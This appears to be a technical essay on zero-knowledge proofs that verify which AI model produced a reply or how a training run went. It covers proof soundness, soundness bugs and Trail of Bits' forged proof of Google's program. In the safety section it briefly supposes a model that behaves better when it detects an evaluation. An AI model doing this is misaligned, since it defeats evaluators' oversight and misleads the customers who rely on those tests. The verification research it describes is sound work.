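The verifier needs a guarantee that the table is close to a codeword, and a bound on how close it must be. Spot-checks can't show that the table is a perfect codeword, because most of them would miss a change to one of the eight entries above. Such a change does no harm, since the table is still closer to the codeword of f than to any other, so the commitment still fixes the weights.

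*Sable* encodes 2²³ numbers as 2²⁴, so half of each table is redundant, as in the toy example. In what cryptographers call the unique-decoding range, fewer than a quarter of the entries are wrong and only one codeword is that close. From there up to about 29% wrong entries, the Johnson bound, several codewords may be that close, but few enough for a security proof to handle. The largest conceivable limit for such a code is 50%, its capacity.

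The limit determines how many spot-checks a proof needs. If the verifier must catch every table in which a quarter of the entries are wrong, one check misses a bad table with probability 3/4. That probability is about 0.71 at the Johnson bound and 1/2 at capacity. To miss a bad table with probability at most one in 2⁷³, the verifier needs about 176 checks with the first limit, 146 with the second and 73 with the third. Most of a hash-based proof consists of opened entries, so the third limit would roughly halve the proof's size.

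Folding complicates this because a cheating prover could commit to a table that is far from any codeword and hope that a random number folds it into one that is close. A proximity gap theorem shows that this almost never works, because if a table is far from the code, almost every fold of it is far too. Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved this up to the Johnson bound in 2020. Many designers conjectured that it holds up to capacity and relied on that conjecture when choosing their number of spot-checks.

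In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, and separately Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen, showed that the conjecture fails close to capacity. They did not refute weaker versions that stop short of capacity. The counterexamples did not produce a forged proof in any system in use, but a system whose designers relied on the strongest conjecture may be less secure than they calculated.

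*Sable*, from November 2026, uses only proven bounds. Its 153 spot-checks provide about 73 bits of security, slightly less than half a bit each, which puts it just inside the Johnson bound. Before the prover learns which positions to open, it must also find a number whose hash meets a condition that about one in a billion numbers satisfy. This adds another 30 bits, because a forger has to repeat the search for every attempt, while an honest prover does it once per proof. *FlashProve-Next*, from the same month, measured its prover with 128 spot-checks, whose security it calculates in the unique-decoding range, and with 100, which needs the Johnson bound. It lists the security analysis for 100 checks as unfinished. Using fewer checks did not speed up the prover, which took 450 seconds with 128 and 461 with 100.

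### A circuit that predicts its own random number

The other assumption is that the hash function behaves like a random oracle, an ideal function that has no code. Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform rely on this, but a real hash function has code, which a circuit can run.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, turned this into an attack on a widely used type of proof based on the GKR protocol. OtterSec (2026) describes GKR as checking a circuit layer by layer with sumcheck. The verifier starts from the outputs, and each sumcheck turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the inputs remains. The prover therefore only has to commit to the inputs, which saves a lot of hashing.

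The attack uses a circuit that computes the verifier's random number and chooses its outputs to pass the check. Suppose the circuit has two outputs, a and b, and the prover claims that both are zero. The verifier checks that a random mixture, (1 − r)·a + r·b, is zero, where r is a hash of the commitment to the inputs. The circuit recomputes that commitment from its own inputs, hashes it to get r, and outputs a = r and b = r − 1. The mixture is then (1 − r)·r + r·(r − 1), which is always zero. For r = 5, the outputs are 5 and 4, and the mixture is −20 + 20. The prover can carry out the rest of the proof honestly, and the verifier accepts the false claim.

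Khovratovich and colleagues showed that such a circuit exists for every hash function. They also showed that, for any circuit and any false output, someone can write a second circuit that computes the same function but lets a proof of the false output pass. Testing the second circuit on examples can't reveal this flaw, so a checker has to read its equations.

The model's provider usually writes the circuit, so it could carry out the attack. But the circuit is public, and computing the proof system's own hash would look out of place in a neural network. The attack would be easier to hide in a circuit that has a good reason to compute that hash, such as checking the weights against a published digest or verifying another proof. Systems that prove the execution of any program are more exposed, because the attacker can choose the program.

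The attack also depends on the prover committing to so little. *Sable* uses GKR for its lookup tables, but it puts the weights and the model's intermediate values into one commitment before it draws the random numbers for these lookups. To predict those numbers, a circuit would have to hash its own intermediate values, including the ones it produces while computing that hash.

Defenders of Fiat–Shamir point out that its security proofs in the random oracle model remain correct, but the attack shows that the model leaves something out when the hash fits inside the circuit. One remedy is to choose a hash that needs more sequential steps than the permitted circuits have layers. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a variant of the transform designed to withstand attackers who exploit the hash function's code. Neither remedy proves that Fiat–Shamir is safe with a real hash function. Transparent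 systems rely on that assumption throughout, and so does PLONK, so a trusted setup does not remove it.

By contrast, the faults that OtterSec disclosed in six systems in March 2026 were simple omissions, and according to PostQuantum most of the repairs took one or two lines. OtterSec says the faults usually involve sums and opened values that the prover supplies and the verifier then uses in its equations.

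Hash functions also hold up better against quantum computers than elliptic curves do. The main threat to them is Grover's algorithm, which cuts a trial-and-error search from N attempts to about √N. A margin of 103 bits would fall to around 51 bits, and an attacker would need to run more than 10¹⁵ hash computations one after another on a quantum computer. Designers can restore the margin with more spot-checks and longer digests, but security proofs against quantum attackers have to match each system's details, and *FlashProve-Next* claims no such proof.

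### What proving a large model costs

FlashProve and *Sable* are both hash-based and run on a single graphics card, but they prove different things. The table's figures for FlashProve come from Help Net Security, and the information on FlashProve's commitment scheme comes from *Sable*.

| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
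| Commitment | Reed–Solomon code, BLAKE2b Merkle trees | Reed–Solomon code, BLAKE3 Merkle trees |
| Graphics card | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s, about 44 per second |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one | 19 s on one core |
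| Hides the weights | yes | no |

FlashProve is fast for such a large model partly because it requires a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The prover works only on the weights that the tokens use and loads them one layer at a time, but it still needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory. Its speed also depends on proving 24 requests together. A batch takes about 220 seconds, so a customer can't get a proof much sooner than that.

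The 110 tokens per second count all the text the model reads, most of which may be the question. According to *Sable*, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one the model ranks first after the given text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. A *Sable* proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices between likely words and the rule for when to stop. Without a check on the stopping rule, a provider could cut an answer short and still pass.

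Relative to ordinary inference, FlashProve takes more computing time than *Sable*, although their developers compared them with different serving systems. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much graphics-card time as a standard serving system, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A *Sable* proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public prices. Longer texts take more computation because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half of the work.

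Earlier systems were much slower. Infobae reports that VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds. ZKTorch, which uses KZG, was also far slower per token. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code. A trusted setup therefore no longer makes proving faster for language models, but it does make openings smaller. One KZG opening is 48 bytes, whereas *Sable*'s 153 spot-checks average about 0.9 MB each.

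Proofs for smaller models can be quicker to check. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and its proofs took 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. Like *Sable*, DeepProve shows that the finished reply is the one the model would have produced, instead of repeating the word-by-word generation. This avoids a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length.

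DeepProve rests on sumcheck and lookup arguments, but an outside party can't tell from this alone whether it needs a trusted setup. Sumcheck ends with claims about the values of committed polynomials, which can be proved with KZG, inner-product or hash-based commitments. Lim and Yong's system, for example, uses sumcheck with HyperKZG. Anyone who relies on a sumcheck-based proof therefore has to check which commitment scheme it uses.

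*NanoZK* produces proofs of tens of kilobytes and hides the weights, but proving a single block of width 128 took 94 seconds on one processor. For GPT-2, which is six times as wide, the paper projects that proving all the layers would take about 14 minutes on one graphics card.

Zero knowledge adds little work to these proofs. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, puts the extra work at about 3% for VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. *Sable* lacks it for now because nobody has yet worked out how to combine the standard techniques with a prover that handles the model piece by piece. FlashProve has it, but Anthropic warns that proving time could leak information about the weights, and the prototype does not address this risk.

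### Why FlashProve's weight commitment wears out

Every hash-based proof about a model reveals some entries of the same encoded weights, so *Sable* suits only models with public weights. Each *Sable* proof reveals 153 groups of four entries from every column of 2²⁴ entries, and any half of a column's entries determine the rest. Allowing for repeats, someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could solve for every weight.

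The usual protection is to mix random numbers into the polynomial before encoding it. Suppose a provider hides the weight 2 with the random number 5, as 2 + 5X. A customer who sees only the value at X = 1, which is 7, learns nothing about the weight, because every possible weight gives 7 with some random number. If the customer also sees the value at X = 2, which is 12, they can work out that the random number was 5 and the weight 2. The provider therefore needs one random number for each opening. Because the random numbers take up space in the code and slow every step, the designer has to decide in advance how many to include.

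FlashProve's budget is 688,127 batches, according to *Sable*. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, consistent with the 16 million in the press reports. One H100 would take almost five years to use up the budget, and about 1,800 would take a day. When the budget runs out, the provider has to commit to the weights again. The new commitment is a different value, so the provider also has to prove that it contains the same weights, and should save part of the old budget for that proof.

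Only the provider holds a secret here, the random numbers it chooses itself, and it has good reason to protect them. If it ignores the limit, it may expose its own weights, but the customers' proofs stay sound. A leaked setup secret leaves the weights hidden but lets somebody forge proofs.

*FlashProve-Next* removes the limit by opening the weights inside another proof, so the customer learns only that the opened entries matched the commitment. The circuit has to compute the Merkle tree's hash, so the design uses Poseidon2, a hash function built to be efficient in circuits, and relies on the stronger assumption that the hash still behaves like an ideal function when a circuit contains its code. The attack by Khovratovich and colleagues is a reason to examine that assumption closely.

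### Wrapping a transparent proof brings the setup back

An auditor can download 19 or 135 megabytes for a request, but that is too much for a phone user or a blockchain to handle for every answer. Designers therefore shrink the proof by writing the transparent system's verifier as a circuit and proving that this verifier accepted. If they use Groth16 for this second proof, it is 128 or 192 bytes, depending on the curve.

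Google's researchers did this with their proof about the quantum circuits they withheld. According to PostQuantum, they checked the hidden circuit in SP1, a system that proves that a program ran correctly, and compressed the output with Groth16. Groth16 depends on an elliptic curve, so the proof relies on the same kind of cryptography that the circuits are meant to attack.

With a wrapped proof, the customer sees only the outer layer, which is a proof that the prover knows a transparent proof the verifier accepts. Someone who knows the outer setup's t or δ can forge this outer proof without having a transparent proof, weights or a model. The customer therefore no longer benefits from the inner system having no secrets, and has to ask who contributed to the outer string, whether anyone ran phase 2, and whether the curve is still safe. A PLONK wrapper doesn't need phase 2, but its setup still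 has the secret t.

If the wrapper's outer circuit takes the inner verifying key as an input, one good phase 2 ceremony can serve many models and doesn't have to be repeated when they change, because the circuit always contains the same verifier. But anyone who learns the ceremony's δ can then forge proofs about all of those models.

The verifier of a large proof may not fit into one wrapper. For a 4,096-token proof, the verifier of *Sable* computes 4.2 million BLAKE3 steps, down from 17.8 million in an earlier version. *NanoZK* counts about 25,000 equations for computing SHA-256 inside a circuit. If a BLAKE3 step needs as many, the wrapper would need about 10¹¹ equations, roughly 400 times what the Perpetual Powers of Tau string supports. Designers therefore first shrink the proof with more layers of the transparent system and use Groth16 only for the last layer.

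*Sable* includes the first component of such a layer, a circuit that proves BLAKE3 steps at 2.8 microseconds each, or about 12 seconds for 4.2 million. A hash designed for circuits would let the layer use several times less computation, but *Sable* uses BLAKE3 throughout to avoid assuming that a second hash function is also secure. If a provider stops after the transparent layers, the proof is larger than a Groth16 proof but needs no setup ceremony.

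A provider can also give everyday customers the wrapped proof and store the transparent inner proof for anyone who doubts the outer proof's trusted setup. A court or regulator could then check the inner proof directly in a dispute. The stored proofs for the 16.5 million requests that one FlashProve commitment covers would take up about 310 TB.

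## What else must an outside party check before relying on a proof?

Even when nobody can forge a proof, it may prove a different statement from the one the outside party cares about. The verifying key may belong to a faulty circuit, the weight commitment may be to a different model, or the verifier program may have bugs. The proof may also cover a slightly different model from the one that answers customers.

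### Does the key belong to the stated circuit?

Anyone with the circuit can recompute the key of a universal or transparent system. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, proves that an ordinary computer program ran correctly. Its circuit describes a processor that repeatedly fetches and executes instructions, and the key instead identifies the compiled program. An outside party therefore compiles the published source code with the same compiler and checks that the result has the published key. A match only means that the proof is about this program, so somebody also has to read the program.

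### Does the circuit enforce what it should?

If the designer of a circuit leaves out an equation, honest proofs still pass, but so do some false ones.

Suppose a circuit has to divide 13 by 4 and round down, as models do constantly to keep numbers small. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that 13 = 4q + r and that r is between 0 and 3. The right values are q = 3 and r = 1. But if the circuit does its arithmetic modulo 101, q = 28 and r = 2 also pass, because 4·28 + 2 = 114, which equals 13 modulo 101. The prover can choose 3, 28, 53 or 79 as the quotient. Also checking that q is at most 24 rules out the false answers, because 4q + r is then at most 99 and cannot wrap around.

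*Sable* works in a field of about 2³¹ elements, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹, so its circuit needs bounds everywhere to prevent wraparound. In one of its tests, a forger used wraparound to change every token a small model generated. The verifier rejected the forged proof but would have accepted it if one check had been looser.

*SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) includes a short example circuit that takes a square root from the prover and checks only that its square is correct. Modulo 101, both 7 and 94 are square roots of 49, so the prover can use either. Many language models rescale each row of values by dividing it by a square root, and the wrong root would flip the sign of the whole row.

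Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 publicly reported vulnerabilities in SNARK software from 2018 to 2024. They sorted them by the layer in which the mistake occurred:

| Layer | What it contains | Vulnerabilities | Of these, break soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | the equations for the computation | 99 | 94 |
| Backend | the proof system's own programs | 23 | 17 |
| Integration | the application around the proof system | 13 | 11 |
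| Frontend | the compiler that produces the equations | 6 | 2 |
| Total | | 141 | 124 |

In 95 of the 99 circuit vulnerabilities, the circuit had too few constraints. The most common cause, with 32 cases, was a mistake in translating ordinary program logic into equations. In 25 cases developers forgot to restrict an input, sometimes because they expected another part of the software to do it. In 14 cases the program computed a value correctly, but no equation forced a dishonest prover to use that value.

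Most of the reports come from security audits, so the counts show which mistakes auditors find but give little evidence of how many remain in unaudited circuits. Chaliasos and colleagues left ceremonies out.

Some blockchain projects limit the damage from such bugs by allowing only approved parties to submit proofs, though Chaliasos and colleagues note that an approved party can still exploit the bugs. This precaution does not protect customers of a closed model, because the provider is both the only party that can make honest proofs and the party they want to check. Before relying on the circuit, customers need independent people to try to cheat it.

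The customer's own software, which is part of the integration layer, has to compare the question and answer in the proof with the ones the customer sent and received. Otherwise, a valid proof about some other exchange would pass. In *FlashProve-Next*, the customer also adds a fresh random number to each request so the provider cannot reuse an old reply and its proof.

### How Trail of Bits forged a proof for Google's program

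Google's researchers used a zkVM, SP1, for their proof about the quantum circuits (sequences of operations on qubits) they withheld. Their program reads a secret circuit for adding two elliptic-curve points, simulates it on 9,024 random inputs and stops with an error if any result is wrong. It also counts the circuit's operations, qubits and Toffoli gates, and checks the counts against stated limits.

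Anyone can run this program on their own input and make a proof. Two weeks after Google published, the security firm Trail of Bits used two bugs to make a proof with a fake circuit, as described in its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026).

One bug let Trail of Bits hide Toffoli gates from the program's count. Each operation in the secret input has a type, numbered from 0 to 17. The program uses this number first to choose which counter to increase and then to choose which operation to carry out. The compiler had turned both choices into tables of memory addresses, stored near each other. The program did not check that the number was in range, presumably because every check adds to the computation needed for the proof. Trail of Bits chose a number past the end of the first table, so the program read an address from the second and jumped straight to the code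 that carries out a Toffoli gate, without counting it.

The other bug made the circuit easy to design. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1. The program did not check that the three bits were different. If all three are the same bit, a 1 becomes 0 and a 0 stays 0, so the gate erases the bit. Quantum gates can't do this because they must be reversible, and the resulting 0 could have come from either value. By erasing bits, Trail of Bits could build an ordinary circuit and avoid the hardest part of designing a quantum one.

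| | Operations | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer gates | 17 million | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Google, fewer qubits | 17 million | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Forged proof | 8.3 million | 1,164 | 0 |

The fake circuit actually contains almost six million Toffoli gates. The forged proof has the same verifying key as Google's proofs and passes Google's original verification code. Google has since fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says the bugs do not affect Google's scientific claims. The circuit Schrottenloher published later, which has similar resource requirements, supports those claims.

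The cryptography worked throughout. The proof established that Google's program, given some secret input, finished without an error and output these numbers. Readers would take it to mean that a quantum circuit with these resource requirements exists, which follows only if the program has no bugs.

Checking the zkVM itself would not have helped. Reservoir's *SP1 Lean* describes a proof that any values satisfying the equations for SP1's processor give the right result for each instruction. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the forged proof, the processor executed every instruction correctly, including the jump to the wrong place.

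A program that proves a benchmark score or adds up the computation in a training run has the same weakness, because it reads secret data supplied by a developer who may want to cheat. If a badly formed input could make the program skip its counter, the developer could prove that an enormous training run used no computation. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its simulator with good instructions. Before accepting the proofs, regulators should therefore require developers to publish such programs and should give independent researchers time to attack them.

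### Does the commitment belong to the right model?

A weight commitment is a string of bytes, so an outside party needs a way to confirm which model it stands for. With open weights, anyone can check this. In *Sable*, a fixed program converts the released weights into integers and the commitment is a Merkle root of the result, so a customer can recompute it. FlashProve's commitment includes random numbers that hide the weights, so it can't be recomputed from the weights alone. For a closed model, customers depend on an evaluator who required proofs against the same commitment during testing. The provider should publish the commitment in one place, because otherwise it could show evaluators one commitment and customers another.

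An outside party must also check which weights the proof covers, because different versions of a model can share a name. In the FlashProve test, the committed weights were a third party's four-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, so an evaluation of Meta's original release would not automatically apply to them.

A model's behaviour also depends on more than its weights. Providers often put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's question. A provider could test a model with a cautious system prompt and serve it with a permissive one. *FlashProve-Next* includes hidden prompts, number formats and the rule for choosing tokens in its commitment. If a commitment covers only the weights, evaluators have to ask separately which system prompt the provider uses.

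### Is the verifier program correct?

A customer who gets the verifier program from the provider has to trust the provider, who could easily write one that accepts every proof. A verifier written by someone independent can still contain mistakes. The backend vulnerabilities in the survey include an error in the PLONK verifier of gnark, a software library for SNARKs.

FlashProve has two verifiers, as Help Net Security explains. Customers would normally run the fast one, written in C++. The slow one, written in Lean, serves as a reference. The developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

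The theorems do not cover the C++ verifier. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence that it handles ordinary proofs correctly. An attacker would look for an unusual proof that the tests did not include, as Trail of Bits did with Google's program. For an important decision, such as a court case, an outside party should run the Lean verifier as well.

Anthropic also warns that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the software may not describe exactly the same system. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to check that the definitions mean what customers think they mean. If the definition of the model left out a layer, the theorem would still be true, but the proofs would be about the wrong model. The code includes an interactive tool for reading the Lean statements.

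Dalal reached a similar conclusion about VEIL, whose design depends on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. Claude formalised its main theorems in Lean. Dalal considers this strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a replacement for thorough peer review.

FlashProve's prover has no machine-checked guarantees. Customers don't need any, because a faulty prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement. The provider is at greater risk, because a prover that chose its random numbers badly could expose the model's weights. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve is described in its code repository as an unmaintained research project, so faults found later may go unfixed.

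### The model that is proved and the model that is served

Providers usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and adds 10, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 10.4 to 10 twice and gets 10. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 10.8, which rounds to 11. On a graphics card, the order depends on the software and on how many requests the card handles at once. The same question can therefore get different answers, since one different token can change the rest of the answer.

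FlashProve and *Sable* avoid the problem by defining an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result, but this version is a slightly different model. *Sable* compares its integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original in a 16-bit floating-point format. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the two models had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher, whereas a common 8-bit floating-point format raises it by only 0.7%. About a third of the loss comes from using 8-bit numbers in part of the attention calculation. Wider numbers would avoid that part but make proving an estimated 30 to 68% slower.

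The difference is smaller on tests of ability. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For FlashProve, *Sable* cites figures showing that the most likely token differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text, but it cites no results on tests of ability.

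Small differences at each position add up over a whole reply. If 6.8% of tokens differ independently, a 50-token reply matches completely about 3% of the time, and a 200-token reply less than once in a million. FlashProve's developers compared 192 stored replies from a floating-point system with the integer model. Ticong reports that none matched the integer model's top choice at every position, and rightly notes that this does not suggest anyone had swapped the model. An honest provider would fail such a check almost every time.

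FlashProve also offers a looser rule that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. The looser the rule, the more easily replies from a similar but different model can pass.

A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model. *Sable* includes software for this. On one graphics card, it generated text as fast as an 8-bit floating-point system when handling one request, and at 79% of that system's speed when handling 32. With 32 requests, it also took 2.7 times as long to process the questions. If a provider does this, evaluators should test the integer model too, because customers no longer use the floating-point one.

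Attestable also proves a model with integer matrix multiplications, which the company calls a temporary limitation, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

### Sampled checks with a tolerance

*FlashProve-Next* lets the provider keep serving its floating-point model. While the model runs, the software records the values passed between blocks of the computation. The provider then commits to this record, and a hash selects some blocks and tokens at random. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output differs by no more than rounding could explain. Errors do not build up from block to block, because each comparison starts from the recorded inputs. In tests on five models, this check rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix and expert calculations.

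The proved claim is weaker than FlashProve's. By default, the claim is that less than half of the computation, measured by computing work, was out of range, and that less than half of the tokens broke the provider's rule for choosing them. A provider could skip 49% of the computation in every reply, or replace 49% of the tokens, and the claim would still be true.

A provider that did this would usually fail any given attempt, because one bad sample is enough to reject the proof. The default is 315 samples in three groups of 105. If one group covers the tokens, a provider that replaced a tenth of them would pass about one attempt in 64,000. But the provider can retry in private, as with Lim and Yong's sampled chunks, and the default settings allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts. Lowering the thresholds from one half to one tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation to produce a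 proof.

Some shortcuts pass the check whatever the threshold is. A model's attention gives each earlier token a weight, and leaving out tokens with tiny weights changes the result by less than rounding does. On Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew which tokens to leave out could skip 12 to 15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. *FlashProve-Next* also describes a shortcut that sets the values for the earlier text to zero partway through the model. In a model with 80 layers, this could remove 92% of the computation on that text while making only about 4% of the blocks count as wrong. Nobody has measured how much worse the replies would be.

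These thresholds make sense for a customer who suspects the provider of using a smaller model to save money. That substitution makes nearly every block wrong, so even a few samples expose it. The thresholds are much less useful against an intruder who changes a few words. Replacing one token can turn a refusal into an agreement, and *FlashProve-Next* explicitly excludes such small changes. An auditor worried about tampering needs a proof that covers every token exactly.

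### What a proof of identity shows about safety

When proofs tie an evaluator's tests and a customer's reply to the same weight commitment, the evaluation also applies to the model that answered the customer. The proofs don't make the evaluation more reliable. If the evaluator missed a dangerous ability, the customer's model has that ability too, and if the model behaved better because it detected the test, it may behave worse for the customer. A proof that a reply came from the model is valid even if the reply is harmful.

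A proof also covers only the reply it accompanies. A provider could use a tested model for customers who ask for proofs and an untested one for everyone else, or run another model inside the company. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development. They could do so only as part of a wider system, because a proof that one model gave one answer does not rule out other models or training runs.

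*FlashProve-Next* also doesn't establish when the computation took place. It proves that the provider has a record of a valid computation, but the provider may have made that record after sending the reply. The provider could write a reply with a cheap model and then run the advertised model on the text. If the advertised model's rule would have chosen every token, the customer has lost nothing. Any tokens it would not have chosen count towards the threshold.

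### Proofs about training

Many rules for frontier AI depend on how much computation a developer used for training, and regulators have to rely on what developers report. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to prove such facts for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Before the run, the developer commits to a private specification of the model and the training method. During the run, the computers commit to their intermediate results, and the system records the network traffic between them. A zkVM with special support for the floating-point formats used in training then checks the actual calculations, so they don't need an integer version. One kind of proof covers the initial state at the start, a second covers steps of the run while it is in progress, and a third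 shows that the run still satisfies a policy, such as a limit on computation.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable prototype would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%. They expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years. Their plan lists thirteen open problems, so the 36-month estimate depends on a lot of successful research.

Even with working proofs, an outside party would have to trust that the network records are complete, because a developer could do extra work on machines that nobody observes. A second, undeclared training run would not appear in the proofs about the first. States that agree to limit training therefore still need some way to find hidden data centres. The policy proofs also depend on a program that checks the developer's secret data, and that program could have bugs, as Google's did.

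### Hardware attestation and recomputation

The main alternatives to a proof need much less computation, but they require trust in different people. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the program it is running, using a key that its maker controls. *FlashProve-Next* points out that the outside party must trust the maker's keys, the chip's internal software and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing. Only certain graphics cards support attestation, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do not.

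Attestation protects customers well against an outside intruder, but less well against the provider, which usually has the chips in its own buildings and can tamper with them. It is weaker still between rival states, because the state that controls the chip's maker could obtain false signatures. Attestation's advantage is that the provider can serve its normal floating-point model at nearly normal speed.

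In recomputation, someone else runs the model on the same question and compares the results. They need the weights, the full text and the random numbers used to choose tokens, which customers of a closed model never get. If the model runs in floating-point arithmetic, the results will differ slightly even when everyone is honest. TOPLOC, one of the methods that *Sable* describes, therefore compares hashed features of the model's internal values and accepts small differences, so its result is statistical. In other schemes, several parties run the model and a referee settles disagreements. These schemes need exact repeatability and at least one honest party with the weights.

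| Evidence | Who needs the weights | What the outside party has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's signed statement | provider | the provider |
| Hardware attestation | provider | the chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| Recomputation | provider and whoever repeats the work | at least one honest person who repeats it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | provider | the proof system and any setup, the circuit and the verifier program |

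If an auditor is allowed to hold the weights, rerunning the integer model on a random sample of requests is usually better than a proof. It takes about as much computation as producing the original answers, far less than a proof. But customers would have to trust the auditor, and a foreign state probably wouldn't trust it. A proof can convince both without giving either the weights.
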